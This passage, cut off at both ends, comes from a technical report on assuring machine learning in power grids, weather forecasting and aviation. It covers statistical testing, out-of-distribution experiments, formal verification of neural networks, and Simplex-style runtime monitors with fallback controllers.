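The old evidence keeps some value if the operator can argue that the new network is no worse than the old one. An operator with 95% confidence in the old version and 90% confidence in that argument can claim at least 85% confidence in the new version before further testing. Rerunning the old test states through the new network supports the argument, unless the team used those states for retraining.

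The operator could instead keep the same network for 30 years, but the grid would change in that time. A more practical option is to add an independent fallback, so that the network itself can be less reliable. If the fallback caught nine in ten of the network's misses, the network could miss one state a year, and three years without a miss would be enough to show that it met this limit.

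## Testing for conditions the data do not contain

Thirty years on the grid without a failure would still be no evidence of how a machine learning system would perform in a heatwave hotter than any in those years. To get that evidence, an operator has to create the conditions itself, and its options depend on how much anyone knows about those conditions.

### Known, imagined and unlisted conditions

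Some conditions are rare but recorded, such as a storm with two lines out of service. The operator can simulate more of them and score them separately. *Dependable Neural Networks for Safety Critical Tasks* (O'Brien, Goble and colleagues, 2019) shows how to turn the separate scores into a failure rate for a new mix of conditions by multiplying the rate in each condition by that condition's share of the new mix and adding the results. In the earlier comparison, the grid network missed 1% of the 1,000 insecure states in ordinary weather and 40% of the 50 in storms, or 30 of 1,050 a year. If the number of insecure storm states tripled to 150, it would miss 10 + 60 = 70 of 1,150, and its miss rate would rise from 2.9% to 6.1%. The operator can work this out without running a new test, but only if it has already tested every condition in the mix.

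Other conditions are easy to imagine but do not appear in the data, such as the loss of a newly built undersea cable at peak demand. The operator needs a simulator, or records of a similar event on another grid, to test for these.

There are also conditions that nobody has listed. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) separates risks that people cannot imagine from "unknown knowns", which people know about but do not recognise as risks. Asking more people can uncover the unknown knowns. Before 2020, for example, governments listed pandemics on their risk registers, but models for forecasting electricity demand did not account for them. Nobody can write a test for a condition that nobody has thought of, so the nearest substitute is to leave a known condition out of a model's training data and measure how well the model handles it.

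### A weather model in daily use

Weather forecasting is the best place to study this kind of testing, because AI models run there every day and forecasters can soon check the predictions against the actual weather. Traditional forecasts solve the equations of air motion on a supercomputer. Most AI models instead learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model. They predict the atmosphere a few hours ahead, then run repeatedly on their own output to reach ten days or more. No theory explains why this should work for weather unlike any in the past.

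The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) supplies forecasts to national weather services. Its AI model, AIFS, became fully operational on 25 February 2025, according to *An update to ECMWF’s machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025). An ensemble version, which produces many forecasts to show the range of likely outcomes, followed in June. ECMWF reports that the AI ensemble improves on the physics-based one by up to 25%. The AI ensemble does worse on some conditions high in the atmosphere, such as temperature at the 100-hectopascal level, about 16 kilometres up.

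The single-forecast version also did well at first. Slides from ECMWF (2026) describe how it then began to predict blobs of rain far from any real weather system, which staff called "rain pox". ECMWF had upgraded the physics-based system that supplies the AI model's starting conditions, which changed the soil moisture values. The AI model had learned a false relationship between soil moisture and rainfall, which had done no visible harm until then. ECMWF corrected the starting conditions and retrained the model with less weight on soil moisture, which also slightly improved its scores.

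This was an unknown known, since ECMWF's own staff had made the change. It could happen again, because AI weather models rely on physics-based ones for training data, starting conditions and benchmarks, as *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out. ECMWF upgraded its AI and physics-based models together on 12 May 2026. ECMWF's *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* compared them over January to March and found that the new AI version had not fully learned how the upgraded physics model treats temperature over sea ice. ECMWF thinks this is probably because there was too little winter training data. Its *Newsletter No 187* (2026) says the centre does not aim to replace physical modelling with AI.

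### Training without the strongest cyclones

Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested extrapolation directly by controlling what a model could learn from. They used FourCastNet, an AI weather model that is relatively cheap to train, and prepared five versions of the ERA5 data for 1979 to 2015:

- all the data;
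- the data without any moment when air pressure somewhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removes roughly all cyclones of Categories 3 to 5;
- the data with the same number of moments removed at random, but with every strong cyclone kept;
- the data without strong cyclones in the western Pacific;
- the data without strong cyclones in the North Atlantic.

They trained five networks on each version, 25 in all, and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, using 51 slightly different starting states for each storm.

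The networks that had trained on strong cyclones forecast these storms fairly well, though somewhat too weak. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, almost all of their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Lee would weaken at first and that its pressure would stay above 980 for all five days. Across the 20 storms, the cyclones in their forecasts intensified for about a day, until the real pressure neared the 988 limit of the training data, and then almost stopped intensifying. A few runs reached 970, but only because they were becoming numerically unstable.

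Removing data at random did not make the networks less accurate, so the smaller quantity of data was not the cause. The usual scores did not reveal the problem, because all three groups of networks were about equally accurate on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of strong cyclones.

Networks trained without strong cyclones from just one ocean forecast that ocean's strong cyclones much better than networks trained without any, and many of their forecasts reached pressures well below 970 hPa. For three of 13 Pacific storms, they matched the networks trained on all the data. Every training set also included storms outside the tropics with equally low pressure, but these are driven by different physics and did not help. An operator should therefore check whether its data contain events with the same mechanism as the one it is concerned about, which matters more than whether they contain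 equally extreme values.

Sun and colleagues tested one model and one kind of event, but they expect other AI weather models to share the weakness. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. A storm-generating model from which 96 extreme rainstorms, including Hurricane Harvey, had been withheld still produced storms in the excluded range of duration and intensity. However, the researchers had specified that the storm should be extreme, whereas a forecasting model has to predict an extreme storm without being given that information.

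### Record-breaking weather

Retraining is expensive, so other researchers test finished models on weather that broke records after the training data ended. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compares three AI models with ECMWF's main physics-based forecast. The paper defines a record as a value more extreme than any at the same grid point in the same calendar month from 1979 to 2017. By this definition, 2020 had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

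The AI models were mostly better over the whole year, but the physics-based model was better in record-breaking conditions at nearly all forecast lengths. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to how far the record was exceeded. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with extrapolation.

In October 2026, two groups replied that the test was unfair to these AI models because their training makes them forecast an average. Suppose tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 38 or 42 degrees, and the record is 41. The best forecast of the average is 40, but it will always be two degrees too low if researchers look only at the days that broke the record.

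Both groups therefore tested AI ensembles, which forecast a range of outcomes, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble for 2022. *Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) used a score that covers the probability and size of records and includes days without one. For forecasts two days ahead, all four AI ensembles scored better than ECMWF's, by 18 to 34% for heat and 34 to 41% for cold. For wind, three scored 16 to 19% better and the fourth scored 29% worse.

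For Google's WeatherNext 2, one of the best-known ensembles, about 99% of the improvement on heat came from cases in which no record was broken. It gave fewer false alarms but was hardly better at forecasting the records themselves. A weather service would still value fewer false alarms, but they should give little reassurance to a grid operator whose main fear is a missed danger.

*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 39 and 45% of heat records were hotter than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17% for WeatherNext 2. A standard statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to between 9 and 16%, so on this measure the AI model had an advantage only over the uncorrected physics-based ensemble. When the forecasts were checked against weather station readings,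 both AI ensembles in the study missed at least half of the records, and the physics-based ensemble missed slightly more than 60%.

The results also depend on which dataset is treated as the truth. Wessel and colleagues compared ERA5 with ECMWF's operational analysis, another estimate of the actual weather. Of the heat records in either dataset, only 29% appeared in both. When Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the model comparison for 2020, switching between these two references reversed the ranking on temperature records. The physics-based model had smaller errors on wind records with either reference.

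The general claim that AI models fail beyond local records no longer holds for heat, but the evidence for it is stronger for wind. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that the model behind WeatherNext 2 predicted cyclone positions better than the physics-based ensemble for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, but still underestimated the strongest winds.

Weather that breaks a local record may still resemble events elsewhere in a global model's training data. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 73 studies, discusses the 2024 rainfall in Dubai, which was about twice the regional maximum in the training data. Two AI models forecast it up to eight days ahead, probably because similar storms had occurred elsewhere. This is consistent with the cyclone experiment,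 in which training on strong storms in one ocean improved forecasts of strong storms in another. Messori and colleagues advise testers to report familiar and unprecedented extremes separately, start all models from the same conditions, and check the forecasts against independent observations.

### Electricity demand in the 2020 lockdowns

In March 2020, electricity forecasters faced a condition they had not listed for testing. Their models typically predicted demand from the weather, the calendar and recent consumption. When governments closed businesses and told people to stay at home, the calendar became much less useful for prediction, because demand on a weekday could look more like demand on a Sunday.

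Suppose a model's forecasts are normally off by 1.5%, and demand suddenly drops by 15%. If the model did not account for the drop, it would forecast 100 units when people used 85, an error of nearly 18%. Recent consumption data would correct part of this error within days, but the forecasts would still include the usual difference between Sunday and Monday.

David Obst, Joseph de Vilmarest and Yannig Goude restored much of the lost accuracy in France by continually adjusting the model's parameters in response to its latest errors. They also used data from Italy, where the national lockdown had begun about a week earlier. Yize Chen, Weiwei Yang and Baosen Zhang added data on people's movements and applied what the model learned in each region to the others. They reported errors less than a third as large as those of conventional methods.

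These repairs worked because forecasters learn each day's true demand soon afterwards. The grid network in the invented example has no such feedback unless the operator runs the full calculation.

### Equal scores, different models

Two networks trained on identical data can score the same on held-out data and still behave differently in new conditions. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that differ in this way. They trained copies of an image classifier that differed only in random choices, such as the starting values of the parameters. The copies were almost equally accurate on ordinary test images, but their accuracy varied much more on distorted ones.

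They also give an example from epidemics. Early case numbers show how fast an infection is growing, but many combinations of contagiousness and length of illness produce the same growth. Models that agree perfectly in the first weeks can therefore predict very different peaks.

Suppose a grid's northern lines have carried heavy flows only on very cold evenings. Network A has learned to report "insecure" when the flow is heavy, and network B when the temperature is low. In a heatwave, air conditioning produces the same heavy flows.

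| | Held-out test: 10,000 states, 100 insecure | Simulated heatwave: 1,000 states, 400 insecure |
|---|---|---|
| Network A | 2 misses, 48 false alarms (99.5% accurate) | 10 misses, 20 false alarms (97% accurate) |
| Network B | 2 misses, 48 false alarms (99.5% accurate) | 400 misses, no false alarms (60% accurate) |

Testing A and B on twenty heatwave states would distinguish them if eight of those states were insecure, because A would probably catch at least seven and B would catch none. A larger held-out test from the same archive would not distinguish them. A stress test can expose a gross failure with very few cases, even though proving a very low failure rate takes decades.

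If engineers suspect a shortcut like B's, they can break it by adding simulated states with heavy flows in warm weather to the training data. The National Academies recommend this approach for false correlations that engineers can anticipate. Engineers should also repeat the stress tests after every retraining, since a new random start could replace a model like A with one like B.

Engineers can look for shortcuts they do not suspect by training several copies of a model and searching for conditions in which the copies disagree. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Agreement is much weaker evidence, because the AI models in the study of weather records tended to go wrong on the same events.

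### Leaving out, simulating and searching

A leave-out test repeats the cyclone experiment on the operator's own data:

1. Choose a whole region, year or type of event to leave out. Picking individual states at random is not enough, because consecutive states are nearly identical.
2. Keep that block away from training and every design choice. Sun and colleagues also removed the two moments before each strong cyclone, because one stage of training looked two steps ahead.
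3. Train several networks without the block, and several more with the same amount of data removed at random.
4. Test both groups on the block, and count misses and false alarms separately.

Leaving out a year mostly tests how the model handles ordinary variation, while leaving out a type of event is a harder test. For the grid, the operator might leave out every storm, or every state in which a particular line was out of service. Training Sun and colleagues' 25 networks took about 700 days of processor time, but a neural network for the grid is usually far smaller. The result applies to the training method rather than to the finished network, which will normally have been trained on the omitted data as well.

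When engineers have no data on a condition to hold out for testing, they can simulate the condition. *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution* (2024) used a physics-based model to simulate the 2017 storm that struck California's Oroville Dam in past, present and future climates, then checked whether AI models reproduced the differences. In the future climate, two of the AI models lost almost all of the difference within a day of forecast time. Such a test cannot reveal errors that the AI model and the simulator share.

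Engineers can simulate effects without knowing their causes. They could have tested how a forecasting model would respond if demand fell by 20%, or if Monday's demand looked like Sunday's, without foreseeing a pandemic. They can also simulate a sensor that reports old values or an upgrade that shifts one input. ECMWF might have found the soil moisture problem earlier by changing each of the AI model's inputs in turn and checking for implausible rain forecasts.

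Adversarial search uses an algorithm to find the conditions that cause trouble. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started from Hurricane Fiona, which travelled north over the Atlantic in 2022. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to bring the forecast closer to a chosen disaster. Small changes were enough to make the forecast storm turn west into the American coast, as Hurricane Sandy did in 2012, but with a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower.

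For the grid, the search could vary demand, generation and line outages within realistic limits and look for states that the network classifies as secure with high confidence. Engineers then run the full calculation to find which of those classifications are wrong, and judge whether the states could really occur. If the search finds no errors, the network may be sound, or the search may have missed them. Engineers can check the search by running it on a network with a known fault, such as B.

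### Whether familiar accuracy predicts new accuracy

A model's accuracy in familiar conditions sometimes predicts its accuracy in new ones, but not reliably. Image classifiers lost 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a new set of test images that Benjamin Recht and colleagues introduced in 2019, but the models that had been better on the original ImageNet were generally still better on the new images. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by John Miller and colleagues, found a similar pattern for many models and several kinds of shift, including satellite images and wildlife photographs. The relationship was much weaker for some artificially distorted images and for tissue samples from different hospitals.

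Where the pattern holds, it helps an operator choose between models. It is less useful for approving a model, because nobody knows how far accuracy will fall until they have some labelled data from the new conditions.

The weather studies contain several exceptions to this pattern. Chalumeau and colleagues compared two AI ensembles whose global scores differed by about 1%. One was 3 to 5% better around cyclones, but it underestimated peak winds more than the other did for the first several days of the forecast. Van Velthoven and colleagues found the opposite pattern. In two-day forecasts, two AI ensembles were about 19% worse than the physics-based one on ordinary wind but 16 to 19% better on record-breaking wind.

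The pattern probably holds when new conditions make the task harder for every model in much the same way. It breaks when a shortcut that only some models use stops working in the new conditions. An operator cannot tell which will happen from scores on familiar data.

### What a pass allows the operator to claim

Passing these tests supports a claim only about the shifts they included. Suppose the grid network detects all of 300 independently drawn insecure states in a simulated heatwave, with temperatures up to 43 degrees and at most two lines out of service. By the zero-failure rule, the operator can be 95% confident that the network misses fewer than 1% of such states. That bound does not apply at 46 degrees, with three lines out, or where the simulator is inaccurate.

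Passing tests on several types of event gives only limited evidence about how a training method will handle a new type. Suppose the operator leaves five types of event out of the training data in turn, and the method copes with each one. That counts as only five trials for predicting how it would handle a sixth type, even if each type included thousands of states. By the same rule, five successes exclude only the possibility that the method would fail on more than 45% of event types. Lowering that figure to 10% would take 29 types without a failure. Even this assumes that the next type is drawn at random from the same pool, but the operator could test only types that somebody had thought of.

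A failure is easier to act on. If the network fails in simulated heatwaves, the operator can exclude heatwaves from the operating domain and use the fallback during them, or retrain the network with heatwave data and test it on heatwaves left out of the training data.

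## Proving limits on a trained network's output

A test checks one input at a time, so a network can still go wrong on an input between two that it got right. Formal verification covers every input in a chosen set at once. A trained neural network is a fixed function made of simple arithmetic, so a program called a verifier can try to prove a statement about its output, such as an upper limit.

The proof does not depend on how the network was trained, so it needs no theory of why the network generalises. It also does not depend on how often each input occurs, so it still holds under distribution shift as long as the inputs stay inside the set. Retraining invalidates the proof, but engineers can run the verifier on the new network. That may take seconds or days, whereas the grid network in the invented example would need another 30 failure-free years of testing.

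### A network small enough to check by hand

Many networks consist mainly of rectified linear units, or ReLUs. A ReLU outputs its input if that is positive, and zero otherwise. Take a network with two inputs, x1 and x2, each between 0 and 1:

h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

output = h1 + h2

Suppose safety requires the output never to exceed 1.5. The method of checking this that takes the least computation is interval arithmetic, which passes ranges through the network instead of single numbers. Each ReLU receives an input between −1 and 1, so it outputs a value between 0 and 1, and the sum is at most 2. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove the limit because it allows for both units reaching 1 together. They can't, since h1 reaches 1 only when x2 is 0, and h2 only when x2 is 1.

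Case splitting avoids this mistake. Each ReLU is either on (passing its input through) or off, and in each combination the output is a simple formula:

| h1 | h2 | Output | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | off | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | x1 − x2 | 1 |
| off | on | x1 + x2 − 1 | 1 |
| on | on | 2x1 − 1 | 1 |

The true maximum is therefore 1. Case splitting proves the limit of 1.5, and interval arithmetic does not.

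Modern verifiers start by replacing each ReLU with a straight line that never lies below it, which for an input z between −1 and 1 is (z + 1)/2. The two lines add up to x1 + 0.5, which is at most 1.5, just enough to prove the limit of 1.5 without splitting into cases. Proving a limit of 1.2 would require splitting h1. When h1 is off, the line for h2 already gives a maximum of 1, so the verifier has to split h2 only when h1 is on, which leaves three cases instead of four. If the limit were 0.9, the verifier would return a counterexample, such as x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.5, where the output is 1.

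Each extra ReLU can double the number of cases, so 300 ReLUs can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the verification problem is NP-complete, so no known method avoids this kind of growth in the worst case. Verifiers work in practice by ruling out most cases early.

### The collision-avoidance networks

The standard example is ACAS Xu, a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid others. Its prototype looked up advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. Engineers approximated the table with 45 small networks totalling less than three megabytes. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the other aircraft's distance, direction and heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left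 or right. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

Earlier certification work on the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, which could not rule out errors in encounters that were not simulated. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties as formulas and searched for any input that violated a property.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| If the other aircraft is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | Proved for 41 networks, undecided for 4 | 110 hours for the 41 |
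| In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | Proved for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
| If the other aircraft is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | Both proved for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| Advice is consistent within a particular region (four properties) | Each proved for 1 network | 89 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | Undecided for 1 network | – |
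| With a large vertical separation and previous advice of "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for 1 network | 11 hours |

The 35 failures were acceptable because the engineers did not really need the property they had written. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so they may give "clear of conflict" a bad score even when the other aircraft is far away. The failure in the last row was a real fault, where the network's output did not match the table it was meant to copy. Simulations had already shown signs of it, and the team planned to retrain the network.

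These proofs concern the network's advice and do not show that aircraft following it will avoid collisions. Katz and colleagues left that to future work.

The proofs have become much faster. The first property originally took 110 hours, an average of 2.7 hours per network. The field's annual competition now checks the first four properties on all 45 networks and the other six on one network each, for a total of 186 queries. Each tool has 116 seconds per query. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that three tools solved every query, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. One of the three took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 queries, which appear to test the property that originally averaged 2.7 hours per network.

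### Networks that approximate optimal power flow

Optimal power flow calculates the cheapest generator settings that meet demand without overloading anything. A trained network can approximate this calculation much faster, but the settings it produces may break a limit. The operator therefore wants to know the worst violation that any demand in a given range can produce.

*Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) explains how to calculate the largest violation exactly. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 when the unit is on and 0 when it is off, and standard optimisation software searches for the demand that causes the largest violation. This works if the grid's equations are linear. In the full alternating-current (AC) equations, flows depend on products of voltages and on sines and cosines, and the exact problem often becomes intractable. According to the paper, exact methods are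 therefore mostly limited to checking moderately sized networks with linear constraints after training. Its own method uses straight-line bounds, which take less computation, and calculates them during training so that training reduces the worst case.

Andreas Venzke and colleagues published the first guarantees of this kind in 2020, for the linear version of the problem on test grids of up to 300 buses (the points where lines, generators and loads meet). The proved worst violations were up to ten times as large as those found by random sampling. These violations occurred at the edges of the range of demand used in training, and training on a wider range than the network would need reduced them.

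*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of competition queries that are the best public evidence for the AC equations. The networks take between 22 and 402 inputs, which are the active and reactive power drawn by each load, so the largest covers 201 loads. Each query varies demand slightly around a pattern with a known good solution and tests whether the worst violation of one kind of constraint (power balance, line limits, generator limits or voltage limits) stays within a tolerance. To make this possible, the benchmark's designers built the AC equations into the network as extra layers.

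In 2025 fewer than half of the competing teams voted to put these queries in the main contest. The 2026 main contest included them, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, decided 68 of the 69, proving 62 and finding violations beyond the tolerance in six. The queries' designers had set the tolerances so that a simple search would not easily find a violation, so in those six cases such a search could have given false reassurance. The 62 proofs cover only small changes around chosen demand patterns, and the designers concede that these changes do not exactly match physical laws.

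Some of these limits hardly need a proof, since a simple check during operation can stop a generator's setting from exceeding its maximum. Line flows and power balance are harder to enforce because they depend on all the settings together.

### What verifiers can handle now

α,β-CROWN decided 3,164 of the 3,373 queries in the main contest in 2026. The results for individual benchmarks show that a network's size is a poor guide to difficulty:

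| Networks | Parameters in each | Queries decided by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | 13,000 | 186 of 186 |
| AC power flow | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | 18 of 18 |
| Traffic-sign readers | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 |

The transformers are about 2,000 times smaller than VGG-16, but their arithmetic is harder to analyse. The difficulty of a proof also depends on how far the inputs may vary, and some VGG-16 queries allow only a single pixel to change.

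Benchmark designers often choose queries that are neither trivial nor hopeless, so these shares do not predict how a verifier will do on an operator's own network. A better indication comes from 60,000 unselected queries on six image classifiers trained to resist small changes to their inputs. α,β-CROWN left 5% undecided after 1,000 seconds each, and it often found that the property being checked did not hold. One classifier labelled 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly, but only 66% were both labelled correctly and proven to keep that label under small changes to the pixels.

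Verifiers are software and can have bugs too. In the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and a tool with a late bug gave 955. Errors can also go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer queries, 77 more than α,β-CROWN. The benchmark's designers had removed most images with known counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may not expose false proofs as a result. ACT gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, so its perfect score on this one needs checking.

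Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but checking a proof requires a separate program. The competition's organisers hope eventually to require every verifier to output its proof in a form such a program can check. Being able to check the proof would matter more than who wrote the verifier. The runner-up in 2026, Vibecheck, had no wrong answers, and its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code.

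Rounding causes a subtler problem, because many verifiers assume exact arithmetic while the network runs in finite precision. Ladner and colleagues note that a result very close to a limit can change with the software that runs the network. Moving a model onto aircraft hardware can also alter it slightly, for instance by storing its parameters less precisely (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023, *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems*). Engineers should therefore verify the version that will run, and prove a slightly stricter limit than they need.

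### When there is no formula

A verifier can prove a property only if someone can write it as a formula. This is easy for "the generator exceeds its maximum", but nobody has a formula for "these pixels show a pedestrian". Bensalem and colleagues discuss a specification language that includes the term pedestrian(x), meaning that x really is a pedestrian. Engineers can use this term to state what the whole vehicle must do, but a verifier that has only the pixels cannot evaluate it.

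Researchers usually prove local robustness instead. They take a photograph labelled by a person and prove that the network gives the same label to every image whose pixels each differ from the original's by less than a small amount. In the transformer queries, that amount is 1/255 of the brightness range. Durand and colleagues point out that such changes resemble sensor noise but not a change of brightness or scale. If the photograph showed a pedestrian, another taken from a step to the left would fall far outside the proved set.

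An image generator can make a camera-based network easier to verify. One competition benchmark uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. A second network generates the camera image from the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that describe the surroundings. The verifier then has only four inputs to vary, and several tools decided all 60 queries. The results apply only to images the generator can produce, which may not include a wet taxiway at dusk.

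Whether an insecure state can be written as a formula depends on the kind of insecurity. In the linear approximation of a grid, the flow on each line after an outage is a weighted sum of the power entering and leaving at each point. An overload is then a simple inequality, and a verifier could search for any overloaded state that the network classifies as secure. But the proof would be subject to the approximation's errors, which were severe for the linear screen in Manoharan's study. The AC equations are more accurate but make verification harder. Checking stability after a sudden fault takes a long simulation, and there is no practical formula to give the verifier.

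Some useful properties can be stated without knowing the right answer, because they compare the network's outputs on two inputs. In the linear approximation, if every injection of power grows by 10%, every flow after an outage also grows by 10%, so an overload cannot disappear. The network should therefore never change its classification from "insecure" to "secure" when all injections grow by the same proportion. In 2017, Katz and colleagues could prove properties involving two copies of a network only when the network was small, but the competition's new specification language, released in 2026, supports such properties. A network could satisfy this property and still be wrong, but a violation would reveal a classification that makes no physical sense.

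### When the input set leaves something out

The limit on the toy network holds only while both inputs stay between 0 and 1. At x1 = 1.5 and x2 = 0, the output is 2.

Engineers usually define the set of inputs a proof covers by giving each input a range. These ranges can leave out conditions that matter and still include combinations that cannot occur. For example, a range based on past demand may exclude the next heatwave, while the ranges for solar output and time of day may allow full solar output at midnight. A counterexample at that point is irrelevant but still prevents the proof. Engineers can add constraints to remove such combinations, provided they are sure the combinations are impossible.

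A proof can also remain valid but stop being useful when the grid changes. If the grid gains solar panels that behave in a new way, the network's output still stays within the proved limit for every reading in the set. But that limit may no longer keep the grid secure, because the same readings now come from a changed grid.

### Joining proof to sampling

Researchers have proposed several ways to combine proof, which gives certainty about a limited set of inputs, with sampling, which gives a probability for the whole operating domain.

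Suppose the operator divides part of its operating domain into regions and proves for each that the network never classifies an overloaded state as secure. It then draws 3,000 independent states from operation and finds that all of them lie in proved regions. By the zero-failure rule, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.1% of states from the same conditions lie outside those regions. Dangerous errors, as the formula defines them, can occur only outside the proved regions, so the operator can be equally confident that their rate is below 0.1%.

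An ordinary test with 3,000 error-free states would give the same 0.1% figure, but it would require running the full calculation on each one. Here the operator only checks whether each state lies in a proved region, which takes almost no time. Reaching one in a million would still take three million states, or more than 28 years of five-minute readings. However, the verdict on a state outside the regions is unproved but not necessarily wrong, and the operator can recognise such a state at once and send it to the full calculation. If 0.1% of verdicts are unproved, about 105 states a year would need the full calculation, which would take 35 hours of computing at 20 minutes each.

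Bensalem and colleagues propose a version for tasks without a formula. They use the network's internal representation of its inputs to group its past decisions into boxes of similar cases. They would then estimate the error rate within each box from that box's labelled examples, and estimate how often future inputs will fall inside any box. Combining the two estimates should give a limit on the overall error rate, but they leave the derivation to future work. The method also needs a lot of data. Showing that the error rate in one box is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 labelled examples without an error, so a thousand boxes would take about three million.

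A guarantee can hold for the current input or only on average over all inputs. The average is enough if the network's failures are unrelated to those of other components. On a power grid, storms make both kinds of failure more likely, so the operator would need a guarantee for the current input.

Durand and colleagues, who worked on autonomous aircraft at Xwing, preferred to rely on sampling alone. They treat the network as a black box and use the guided search that Moss and colleagues applied to runway detection. The search fits a fast stand-in model to the points already tested, then uses it to choose new points and estimate the probability of failure across the operating domain. They argued in 2023 that formal verifiers were too slow and accepted too few kinds of network for real aerospace models. The VGG-16 results weaken the objection about size. Their other objection still holds for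 camera images, because the image changes that verifiers handle best are not the ones a landing aircraft meets.

A grid operator is well placed to prove limits on a neural network's output, because the inputs are measurements and many of the grid's limits are equations. The operator could reasonably prove what those equations can express, such as that power lines stay within their limits over the expected range of demand, and keep using sampled tests to check stability after faults.

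## Monitors and fallback

Besides testing a neural network and proving properties of it, engineers can treat it as untrusted, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, and check it from outside while it runs. In the usual design, the network proposes an action, a simpler check accepts or rejects it, and a fallback takes over after a rejection. Engineers then have to justify the check and the fallback, which they can keep simple enough to analyse, instead of explaining why the network generalises.

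### Safe use of an unverified program

Lui Sha and colleagues developed the best-known version of this design, the Simplex architecture. Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program that is too complicated to verify and a slow one that they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the items in a list but not add, delete or change any. They then check in one pass whether the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct even if the fast program is faulty.

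Controlling a machine is harder, because often nobody can tell whether a single command is correct. Engineers can instead check whether the fallback could still rescue the system after the command. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller and a second one based on the control laws of the older 747. The aircraft should stay within the conditions that the second controller can handle. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a ground-collision avoidance system with a simpler fallback, a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

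*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) compares Simplex with two alternatives. A safety filter changes the network's command as little as possible, but it has to solve an optimisation problem in the time available, and near the edge of the safe region it can switch on and off so rapidly that it wears out equipment. A blending design mixes the two controllers' commands, so if one steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the commands can cancel out and send the vehicle straight into it.

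Simplex hands control over completely to the fallback and needs little computing. In Jäger and colleagues' tests with a mobile robot, each decision took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, less than a tenth of the control period. It is hard to determine which states the fallback can still recover from. If engineers include too many, the system is unsafe, and if they include too few, the check switches too early and loses the network's better performance.

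### One switching cycle

*A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids* (Damare, Roy and colleagues, 2022) applied Simplex to a simulated microgrid, a small local grid with its own generators. A neural network controlled the output voltage of the solar panels, which had to stay within 3% of a 0.48-kilovolt target. The fallback was a droop controller, a conventional device that corrects deviations in proportion to their size.

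A state is recoverable if the fallback can take over there and keep the system safe from then on. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) notes that this definition allows for the system's inertia. For example, a voltage just below the limit and rising fast is still safe but may no longer be recoverable. Damare and colleagues describe the recoverable states with a function h, called a barrier certificate. It is negative in every unsafe state, and they prove that once it is positive, the fallback keeps it positive. Every 3.2 milliseconds, the system goes through this cycle:

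1. The network reads the state of the microgrid and proposes a command.
2. A decision module uses the microgrid's equations to predict what h would be one period later. It subtracts λ, the largest error that the prediction could have.
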